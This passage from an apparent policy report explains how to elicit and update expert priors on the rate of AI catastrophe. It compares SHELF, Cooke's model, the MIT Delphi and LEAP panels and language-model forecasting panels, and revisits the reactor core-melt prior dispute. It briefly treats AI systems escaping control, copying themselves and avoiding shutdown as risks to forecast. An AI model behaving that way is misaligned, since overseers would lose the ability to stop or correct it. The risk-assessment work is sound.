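They can check their answer by splitting the rate into two quantities, a step O'Hagan calls elaboration. Suppose they put the median rate of serious attempts by an AI system to escape control at 1 in 100 per model-year, with quartiles of 1 in 500 and 1 in 20. They put the median chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe at 1 in 500, with quartiles of 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 100. If the observer would consider the two quantities independent, and both follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), their product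 has a median of 1 in 50,000 and quartiles of about 1 in 490,000 and 1 in 5,100. That agrees well with the direct answer. Multiplying the quartiles together would give 1 in 1.25 million and 1 in 2,000, which is too wide because the two quantities are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction. For quantities that are not independent, *Welcome to SHELF v4* (O'Hagan, 2019) offers templates for judging one quantity given a particular value of the other.

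The group still needs a full probability distribution. This table compares a lognormal with a gamma, a common choice for rates, both fitted to the same upper and lower quartiles.

| | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Median | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Upper quartile | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 95% quantile | 1 in 180 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 | 12.6% | 4.4% |
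| Probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 100 | 3.4% | 1 in 11 million |
| Mean rate | 1 in 147 | 1 in 5,200 |

The gamma curve has only two parameters, so it cannot match all three quartiles. It gives a 44% probability, instead of 50%, to rates below 1 in 50,000, and the experts might well accept that. But the lognormal mean is 35 times the gamma mean, and the two curves differ by a factor of several hundred thousand on the chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 100. The experts' quartiles are consistent with either tail, so whoever chooses the curve is making a judgement about high rates that the experts have not made.

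SHELF avoids asking for extreme quantiles, but a prior for catastrophe depends on them. The lognormal curve gives rates above 1 in 10 a probability of only 0.6%, yet those rates contribute about 82% of its mean. SHELF normally leaves the highest plausible value out of the fitting, but cutting the curve off at that value can greatly lower the mean. A cutoff of 1 in 10 lowers it to about 1 in 820, and a cutoff of 1 in 100 lowers it to about 1 in 2,600.

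The facilitator should therefore describe the tail in concrete terms before the group approves a curve. At a rate of 1 in 100, a hundred models in service would cause an average of one catastrophe a year. The experts can say whether the observer would give that a 3.4% chance, dismiss it almost completely, or choose something in between. If they cannot say, the organisers should publish both curves, because the choice also affects how incidents change the prior.

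### When discussion does not bring experts closer

The 2014 panel disagreed over a few percentage points, whereas opinions about AI catastrophe can differ a hundredfold. Discussion seems to do little to change them. In the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, four months of discussion hardly moved either side, though critics suspected that the participants had not engaged deeply enough with opposing views.

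The Forecasting Research Institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

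The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk, so discussion may not have caused even this modest fall. Participants summarised each other's views well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain much of the remaining gap between the groups.

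The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 ideas for short-term tests that might narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The questions most informative to the sceptics were mainly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while those most informative to the concerned group were mainly about research on making AI systems do what people intend.

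Part of the disagreement was about timing. On a question covering a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics put the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future at 2450, and the concerned group put it at 2045. Organisers should find out whether experts disagree about an event or about its date before deciding that they cannot agree. However, a regulator who needs a rate for the next few years will still need an answer about the date.

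This was a particularly hard case because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly. Other adversarial collaborations may change more minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars interviewed said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Rosenberg and colleagues also did not ask their 22 participants what an impartial observer would believe, as a SHELF facilitator would have. A facilitator might have obtained a single distribution from them, but it would have concealed a disagreement that two months of work had barely reduced.

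### SHELF and the classical model compared

SHELF and Cooke's classical model have different strengths for a regulator who must defend a prior.

| | SHELF | Classical model |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | No required test against known answers | Seed questions test every expert |
| Cost | Experts must meet, usually for a day, with a skilled facilitator | Experts can answer separately, but the organisers must develop seed questions |
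| Group pressure | A serious risk, which the facilitator must manage | Little, because experts do not see each other's answers |
| Traceability | The record contains the arguments, but nobody can calculate the result from the private answers | Anyone with the answers can recalculate the result, but the experts have not challenged each other's reasons |

Validation matters most for Carl, who received no weight in the classical model. In a SHELF session, nobody would know that he had scored poorly on the seed questions, and he might be the most persuasive speaker.

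The cost of running SHELF depends partly on how skilled the facilitator must be. The SHELF website suggests that an untrained person who follows the documentation carefully should be able to run a competent session, but O'Hagan considers the facilitator's expertise as important as that of the experts. For a contested question such as AI catastrophe, it seems safer to follow O'Hagan and use a skilled facilitator.

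In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) tested the two methods on the same people. Three specialists in motor neurone disease helped plan a trial of a new diagnostic test and answered ten seed questions, first alone and then as a SHELF group. The researchers also pooled the private answers, with equal weights and with Cooke's weights. Lower scores are better in the first two columns, and higher scores are better in the last.

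| | Squared error of the median | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The classical model had the most accurate medians, and SHELF had the best scores for whole distributions. SHELF's distributions were also narrower, which suited these questions but could be dangerous for a prior on catastrophe. The group had not seen any scores, but its errors resembled those of the two better experts more than those of the weakest. This may reflect good judgement, or only that the better experts were in the majority.

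SHELF's lead is weak evidence that it is the better method, since the comparison used only ten questions and three experts. SHELF may also have benefited because the experts had already considered the questions once before the group session, where a facilitator could explain anything unclear. Williams and colleagues set Cooke's weights by leaving out one question at a time, a procedure Cooke had criticised as biased against his model. Two of the three experts had helped write the trial's funding application, and neither method can remove a bias that most of the panel shares.

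Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, found that almost none of the choices recommended in existing guidelines had empirical support. They made individual judgements their standard method and reserved group discussion for special circumstances, such as when there are few experts.

Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) also found little or no evidence for choosing between the five protocols they compared in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a task-force report for ISPOR, a health economics research society. They suggest SHELF where little is known about a quantity, because experts can learn from each other. But they consider consensus methods less suitable for deciding whether to commission more research, because agreement can hide differences between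 experts and make the final distribution artificially narrow. Both pieces of advice apply to AI catastrophe. A sensible compromise is to hold the discussion, then collect each expert's private distribution again and publish these alongside the observer's. The IDEA procedure already includes a second private round, so organisers would only need to add the observer.

### When to keep two priors

Suppose a facilitator had pressed the 2023 participants to agree on one figure. The midpoint between 0.12% and 20% on a logarithmic scale is about 1.5%, which the typical member of either group would consider wrong by a factor of 13. An ordinary average is 10%, about 80 times the sceptics' median. A rational observer might believe one group is roughly right without knowing which, but a standard single-peaked curve cannot represent that belief, because it would put much of the probability between the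 two groups, where few of the participants' estimates were.

Williams and colleagues note that experts divided between two main hypotheses may prefer to split up and produce two distributions. A regulator should accept two distributions when the experts' private distributions form two clusters that barely overlap and the discussion has stopped producing new arguments. The organisers must first rule out that the split comes from a misread question, for example by asking members of each group to explain the other's case.

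The analyst can then update each prior separately and show the regulator both results. Sometimes the difference will not affect the decision. One of the sceptics in 2023 argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If the regulator needs a single probability, the analyst can assign a weight to each prior and publish the weights. Years without a catastrophe will do little to correct poorly chosen weights. If each group's risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, ten such years would lower the weight on the concerned group's prior only from 50% to 49.3%.

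In some cases, reporting even two distributions would overstate what experts know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and a single figure would hide how little you know. A regulator can also report AI risk as a range, although updating a range on incident reports is harder than updating a prior. Soares and colleagues add that elicitation may not be worth doing if experts know too little to narrow the range.

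Carrying two priors forward also lets each interested party quote whichever respectable figure supports its position. The regulator should therefore decide, before seeing either distribution, what to do if the two priors lead to different decisions.

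## What experts have said about AI catastrophe, and whether it can serve as a prior

Two large panels have recently given numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, and a regulator might want to use one of them as a prior instead of paying for a new elicitation. The first panel, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, covered 24 kinds of risk over five years. The second considered two events, with deadlines as late as 2100.

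### The MIT Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study held between September and November 2025. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

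For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, the panel gave a mean probability of catastrophe of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The experts also considered a scenario with practical, cost-effective safeguards. This table gives the five risks with the highest expected severity.

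| Risk | No new safeguards | 95% confidence interval | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The confidence intervals show how much the panel's mean might have differed with another sample of similar experts, so they are not quantiles of a prior. The intervals would narrow with more experts, even if the new experts knew nothing the others didn't.

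Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that they chose 10% only as a convenient level for comparing risks. Yet they argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument works only if the 10% is roughly right, which they do not claim. International Business Times made a different mistake in the headline of *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), where it presented an average probability of about 20% as a finding about one in five scientists.

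### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the main results.

The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had been less worried about AI than the experts, but at this much lower threshold they were slightly more worried. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. They most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

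The other question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. LEAP asked how likely this would be if AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030, and how likely if it matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The last row of the table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the experts' medians when the question didn't specify a pace of progress.

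| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Not specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The Institute describes the effect of rapid progress as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. A regulator setting rules now will care most about the next few years.

### Whether the two panels agree

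The Delphi study and LEAP's first question both set a damage threshold of $100 billion, but the Delphi study's death threshold is 20,000 times higher than LEAP's. Any single AI-driven event that reached the Delphi study's threshold through deaths or damage would therefore also count for LEAP, so LEAP's event should be more probable over the same period.

The event seems less probable in the LEAP forecasts than in the Delphi panel's. Both LEAP groups gave it a one-in-four chance by 2031. The Institute's wording suggests that this answer, like the one about 2035, assumes that the event happens at all. If so, the experts' overall probability is about 25% of 62%, or roughly 15%, while the Delphi panel gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone. If the one-in-four chance is unconditional, it is slightly above the panel's figure, but it also covers the other 23 risks.

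Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one risk would lead to catastrophe. If all the risks were different names for the same disasters, the probability would be 21.5%. If they were independent, it would be 63% for the five in the table and at least 91% for the full set of 18. The panel's implied probability must lie somewhere in between, since the risks clearly overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helped to make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers also overlaps with other risks, because it does its harm by making other failures more likely.

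Part of the gap between the panels may come from comparing means with medians. If nine experts say 10% and a tenth says 90%, their mean is 18% and their median is 10%. The Delphi experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a few very worried experts could have raised the means a good deal. The 15% for LEAP is also approximate, because the expert who gave the median answer on whether the event happens may not have given the median answer on when.

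The panels also asked about different kinds of harm. A catastrophe in the Delphi study could be a loss of democracy or privacy in which nobody dies, or damage that builds up slowly rather than in a single event. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who objected that AI had already done "substantial" harm, the middle level of the scale. The panellist argued that if 200 graphic designers each lost a year's income of $50,000, the damage would exceed the $1 million needed. By the same reckoning, two million such workers losing a year's income would be a $100 billion catastrophe. It is unclear whether lost wages should count, since MIT FutureTech's published scale refers to "direct financial loss".

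The Delphi's money threshold divided by its death threshold is $100,000 per death, while the same ratio for LEAP is $2 billion. The Delphi's threshold is therefore much easier to reach through financial loss, and LEAP's through deaths. The experts in the two studies may have been imagining quite different catastrophes, so the gap between their answers is poor evidence that they disagree about AI.

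Finally, the Delphi experts may have been unusually worried. Some nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer surveys on AI risk and rate only their own specialities may be more concerned than other experts.

### Why neither study supplies a prior

A regulator who wants to update a prior on incident reports needs more than a probability of catastrophe by some date.

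| Requirement | MIT Delphi | LEAP, 50-death event |
|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Weak, because of intangible and gradual harms | Fairly good, but "AI-driven" needs a rule |
| Unit of exposure | Calendar time | Calendar time |
| Distribution for the rate | No, only for severity | No, only a probability and likely dates |
| Experts scored on seed questions | No | Not for these figures, but possible |
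| Incidents the experts could already have considered | Up to November 2025 | Up to 10 June 2026 |

**Defined event.** LEAP's numerical thresholds are easy to check against an incident report, but its participants also mentioned autonomous and AI-assisted military systems, where AI's role can be hard to judge. If an officer orders an air strike on a target that an AI system suggested, and 50 people die, an investigator needs a rule for deciding whether AI drove the event. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* avoids this difficulty by asking for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, whether or not AI played a part. Its 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Investigators could recognise such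 an epidemic, though they might never learn whether it would have happened without AI.

The experts' unconditional median probabilities for the deaths of 10% of humanity imply an annual rate of about 1 in 1,500 until 2030, 1 in 1,200 from then until 2050, and 1 in 1,600 for the rest of the century. The rate is almost constant, although AI systems will presumably do far more work in 2050 than they do today. Either the experts expect each hour of that work to become much safer, or they did not consider how much work AI systems would be doing. A regulator would need to know which before applying the rate to a fleet of AI agents that doubles in size every year.

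A prior requires a distribution for the rate of catastrophe, but the Delphi experts gave distributions for how bad the outcome might be. If an expert puts 20% on catastrophe and 30% on severe harm, their answer does not show how sure they are of the 20%, and so how far one incident should move it.

A prior that treats each expert's probability as one possible value of the rate, and so reflects only the spread of opinion across a panel, would probably be too narrow. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If "variation" means variance and the same split holds for catastrophe, a prior based on disagreement alone would have a standard deviation about 30% too small.

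LEAP could meet the requirement of scoring its experts more easily than the Delphi could, because its ninth wave also covered quantities that will soon be known. For example, participants forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans would report to the FBI in 2026. The median expert forecast was $25 billion if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. An analyst could use such items as seed questions, although this one partly tests knowledge of how victims report crimes.

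A regulator starting from LEAP should update only on incidents after 10 June 2026, to avoid counting earlier incidents twice. The Delphi's cut-off is less clear because some experts revised their answers in October or November, while others kept their September answers.

LEAP's forecast for the 50-death event comes closest to a usable prior. To make it one, the organisers would have to define "AI-driven" and ask the same people for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the number of events per unit of exposure. Until then, both studies are more useful as a check on a new elicitation. The facilitator should withhold the figures until the experts have written down their private judgements, because a published 21.5% is a strong anchor.

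### Panels of language models

Asking human experts again is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried the Delphi procedure with language models. They prompt copies of a model to answer as imaginary experts, as Murray and colleagues did, and then have each copy revise its answers based on the others' reasons.

Nobody can check these panels' estimates of things that have never been observed, so researchers have tested whether the panels meet conditions that any reliable method should meet. In one set of tests, the panels predicted how often AI systems would succeed on three hacking benchmarks. The predictions correlated with the real results at 0.91 to 0.98, and they improved as the researchers supplied more evidence. The panels also came close to human experts on many questions about cyberattacks. In Murray and colleagues' malware pilot, one model's answers differed from those of one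 human group by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points.

These results are good for estimating benchmark scores, but they are weak evidence about catastrophes. A high correlation shows that a panel can put cases in roughly the right order, but its probabilities could still be wrong. A panel that doubled every true probability would have a perfect correlation. Benchmark scores are also easier to estimate because a model that solves one set of hacking puzzles will probably solve similar ones, whereas a catastrophe that has never happened has no close comparison. When the researchers repeated a human study of melting ice sheets, the models' median sea-level rise for 2050 under high warming was about half the experts' figure. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe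 requires more extrapolation than either sea-level estimate.

An analyst who treated five imaginary experts on the same model as five independent opinions would also be far too confident. On questions about ransomware, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points and the second hardly changed.

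The simulated experts may be more useful for testing questions. One ransomware question gave the share of victims who pay and the average amount they pay. Four of the five personas on each model started by multiplying the two, although the question asked only about the amount. Clearer wording removed most of the resulting gap between the models and the human experts. Organisers could run such a check in an afternoon, before taking up a real panel's time.

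The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) uses the median forecast of four leading language models to estimate the risk of catastrophe. On 10 September 2026, AIRO's forecast was a 0.47% probability that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030, rising to 6% by 2050. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The LEAP experts' medians were 0.3% for 2030 and 2% for 2050.

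In support of these forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that one AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That result is impressive, but it has the same limits as a human expert's good scores on seed questions. The Institute also chooses AIRO's models for their general capability and does not require a good forecasting record.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), AIRO runs every week and each model searches the web for evidence, so this week's forecast may already reflect last week's incident. A regulator who wanted to use AIRO as a prior would have to save the forecast from a fixed date and update it only on later incidents. The models can also find LEAP's published medians, so agreement between AIRO and LEAP would not be independent confirmation.

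### The case against using numbers

Some critics think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to point to the record of similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a reliable theory. This partly works for asteroids, because astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

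Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record cannot validate such judgements. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that under a common scoring rule it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

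This conclusion is too strong, because the number of questions needed depends heavily on the design of the test. About 100,000 are enough if both forecasters answer the same questions, and somewhat more than a thousand are enough if those questions are also all about events with true probabilities below 1%. An AI developer's logs could supply that many rare failures, but good scores on questions about them, as on any seed questions, would not validate a forecast of catastrophe.

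They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and forecasters are penalized severely if they give a very low probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose the upper end of the range. The first point is a problem for anyone recruiting a panel. The second is weaker, because an answer near the upper end can be correct. Someone who gives equal weight to a risk of 1% and a risk of one in a million should say about 0.5%, the average of the two, which is within a factor of two of the higher figure.

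Their most important objection is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and an expert's hunch is not enough. A documented elicitation partly meets this demand, because it lets the public examine the experts' reasons and see whether they are any better than speculation.

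In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief that treats ignorance as the main source of uncertainty about AI, Lohn (2026) would still ask experts for numbers, but for more than a single probability. Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to one. Belief is the first of these, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. The probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two. An expert whose three numbers are 0.25, 0.75 and 0 therefore gives the same 25% probability as one whose numbers are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, even though the second expert admits to knowing almost nothing.

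This distinction is useful, but the method has trouble combining experts' views. Lohn considers two experts, one 15% confident of catastrophe and the other 20%. If they are undecided about the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign those remainders to there being no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of technique can lead to "strange and varied outcomes" and that people may be no better at judging Belief than probability.

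A wide prior also expresses ignorance, and analysts can use Bayes' theorem to update it on incidents. Lohn objects that a distribution imposes a shape nobody can justify, which is a fair criticism of the curves that analysts fit to experts' quantiles. A sensible compromise is to elicit the prior and also ask Lohn's two questions, about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and the strength of the evidence against one.

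### Decisions imply a probability anyway

The usual reply to the critics is that a regulator who refuses to state a probability will still act as if there were one. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) answers Narayanan and Kapoor along these lines. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one, and that people understand such words very differently.

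Stating beliefs as numbers can expose inconsistencies that would be hard to see in words like "negligible", "small" and "unlikely". In one of Hickman's examples, someone puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. That possibility alone contributes one in 100,000 to the total risk, ten times the original estimate, so the three beliefs cannot all be right.

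We can sometimes work out the probability that a decision implies. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government make insurers price severe AI disasters, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. If such an exercise put the cost of one disaster at $100 billion, a safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the probability of disaster would pay for itself if the annual probability without it were above 0.4%. A regulator who rejected the safeguard as too expensive would be acting as if the probability were lower than that.

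This reply shows that regulators cannot avoid judging the probability, but it does not make the experts' figures more accurate. It does make the task easier, because the regulator only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 0.4%. Neither panel settles even that question, because LEAP's event includes accidents that kill 50 people and cost far less than $100 billion, and the Delphi's catastrophes include some that cannot be priced.

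## Fitting the prior and updating it on zero, one or two incidents

Once a panel has stated how likely it considers different rates of catastrophe, an analyst can fit a curve to those beliefs and calculate how any number of incidents would change it. The calculation is short, and most mistakes come from the curve, as a group of nuclear engineers and statisticians found when they argued over one in 1979 and 1980.

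### What the gamma prior's two parameters do

Analysts often use a gamma prior for a rate because it is easy to update. Gamma(α, β) gives each rate λ a density proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ), and its mean is α/β. If events happen independently at a constant rate, the likelihood of n events in an exposure of T is proportional to λⁿ e^(−λT). Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the posterior is Gamma(α + n, β + T). Analysts can therefore read the prior as if the experts had already seen α events in β years.

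Here are two priors that both have a mean of 0.01 catastrophes per year, and their means after 20 more years.

| | Gamma(0.1, 10) | Gamma(2, 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean after no events | 0.0033 | 0.0091 |
| Mean after one event | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Mean after two events | 0.070 | 0.018 |

With the first prior, 20 years without an incident cut the estimated rate to a third, and a single incident makes it 11 times what it would otherwise be. With the second, the same 20 years hardly change the estimate, and an incident raises it by only 50%. In general, the first incident multiplies the mean by 1 + 1/α, and T years without an incident divide it by 1 + T/β.

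The two priors express different degrees of certainty. Gamma(2, 200) has a 90% range from 1 in 560 to 1 in 42 per year. Gamma(0.1, 10) has a median of 1 in 17,000 and a 95% quantile of 1 in 17, so it represents the view that catastrophe is probably very rare but might be quite common. If a survey reports only that experts put the risk at 1% a year, a regulator can't tell which of these priors they hold, or whether one incident should raise the estimate by half or multiply it by eleven.

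An analyst can find α from the ratio between two elicited quantiles.

| 95% quantile divided by median | α | First event multiplies the mean by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 8.4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 28 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 980 | 0.1 | 11 |

It would be sensible to show the panel the last column before they approve the curve. Experts who find it hard to judge a 95% quantile may have a clearer opinion about whether one catastrophe should double or quintuple their estimate.

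Two quantiles determine a gamma prior, but three seldom fit one exactly, so the choice of quantiles matters. *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (Martz, 1979) fitted gamma priors to the core-melt estimates of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). The 5% and 95% quantiles gave an α of 1.125 and a mean of 1.2 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the median and the 95% quantile gave an α of 0.80 and a mean of 0.8 in 10,000. One core melt would multiply the first mean by 1.9 and the second by 2.25, a tolerable difference.

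The type of curve can matter much more. In the SHELF example, a lognormal curve and a gamma curve, roughly Gamma(0.25, 1,300), both fitted the group's quartiles of 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 5,000 per model-year. Suppose there is either no catastrophe or one in the next 100 model-years.

| | Gamma mean | Lognormal mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 147 |
| After no catastrophe | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 2,900 |
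| After one catastrophe | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 170 |

The clean record lowers the lognormal mean twentyfold, because most of that mean came from rates above 1 in 10, and a technology that dangerous would almost certainly have failed within 100 model-years. The two curves started 35-fold apart and end within a factor of two, but if there is a catastrophe, they still differ more than sixfold.

*Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability* (Lewis, 1984) took an approximation to the Reactor Safety Study as its prior and updated it on the absence of any core melt, which lowered the mean by a factor of two to four. The same effect of a clean record probably explains this drop. Martz's gamma priors fell by only about 3% after 310 clean reactor-years, so Lewis's prior must have given more weight to high rates. Lewis was writing almost five years after Three Mile Island and still counted no core melts.

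### The core-melt dispute of 1979 and 1980

George Apostolakis and Ali Mosleh estimated the core-melt rate from all the evidence then available. They started with the operating record of 310 reactor-years. No core had melted, but they counted a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant as 0.03 of a core melt. They then treated the Reactor Safety Study's estimate as an expert opinion and used it to update their distribution. Critics thought the study too optimistic, so Apostolakis and Mosleh assumed that its most likely value of 1.5 in 100,000 was probably ten times too low.

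Rasmussen, the study's director, cited their analysis in his February 1979 testimony to Congress, weeks before Three Mile Island and before the paper appeared in print. At the same hearing, the NRC's chairman said that commercial plants had run for about 440 reactor-years without an accident that significantly affected the public, according to a summary of *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979). An accident that significantly affects the public is a different event from a core melt, and the exposure was also different.

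Martz objected that Apostolakis and Mosleh had put observations in the prior and opinion in the likelihood, the reverse of normal practice. They answered in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (Apostolakis and Mosleh, 1979) that evidence does not have to be statistical, and that for events as rare as core melts the new evidence will almost always be expert opinion. They also did not accept that data are objective. The NRC had found one failure in 7,908 trials of emergency reactor shutdown, while one interpretation of the same experience by an industry research institute had none in 114,332.

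They were right that the order was not the problem. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two functions, and the product is the same in either order. Suppose they had started from a flat prior and represented the record by its likelihood, e^(−310λ). Multiplying this by their function for the study, λe^(−6,667λ), gives Gamma(2, 6,977). Martz put opinion first and got the same answer, once his *Corrigendum* (1980) had fixed an arithmetic error that had added about 6,000 reactor-years to the exposure.

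Apostolakis and Mosleh got a different answer because of the curve they chose to represent the record. They wanted its mean to be 0.03/310, or about 1 in 10,000, and its 99% quantile to be 1.5 in 100, the 99% statistical upper bound for no melts in 310 years. They settled on Gamma(0.12, 120), which has that 99% quantile but a mean of 1 in 1,000. They considered this cautious because the mean was ten times their target.

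A gamma distribution can have a 99% quantile 15 times its mean only if most of its probability lies far below the mean. Half the probability in Gamma(0.12, 120) is below 1 in 63,000, and 5% is below 1 in 13 trillion. No record of 310 reactor-years could justify putting that much probability on such low rates. The error comes from using a confidence bound, which depends only on the likelihood, as a quantile of a belief distribution.

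Robert Easterling of Sandia National Laboratories showed the prior's effect by expressing it as equivalent data in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*. The likelihood of x melts in T reactor-years has the same shape as a gamma curve with α = x + 1 and β = T, so the prior, with an α of 0.12, acted like −0.88 core melts in 120 reactor-years. The function used for the Reactor Safety Study acted like one melt in 6,667 reactor-years, and the prior cancelled most of that melt. By Easterling's reckoning, adding 0.03 melts and 310 reactor-years to the Study's one melt in 6,667 reactor-years should have made almost no difference.

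| | Apostolakis and Mosleh | Martz and Easterling |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Gamma(1.12, 6,787) | Gamma(2, 6,977) |
| Mode, (α − 1)/β | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
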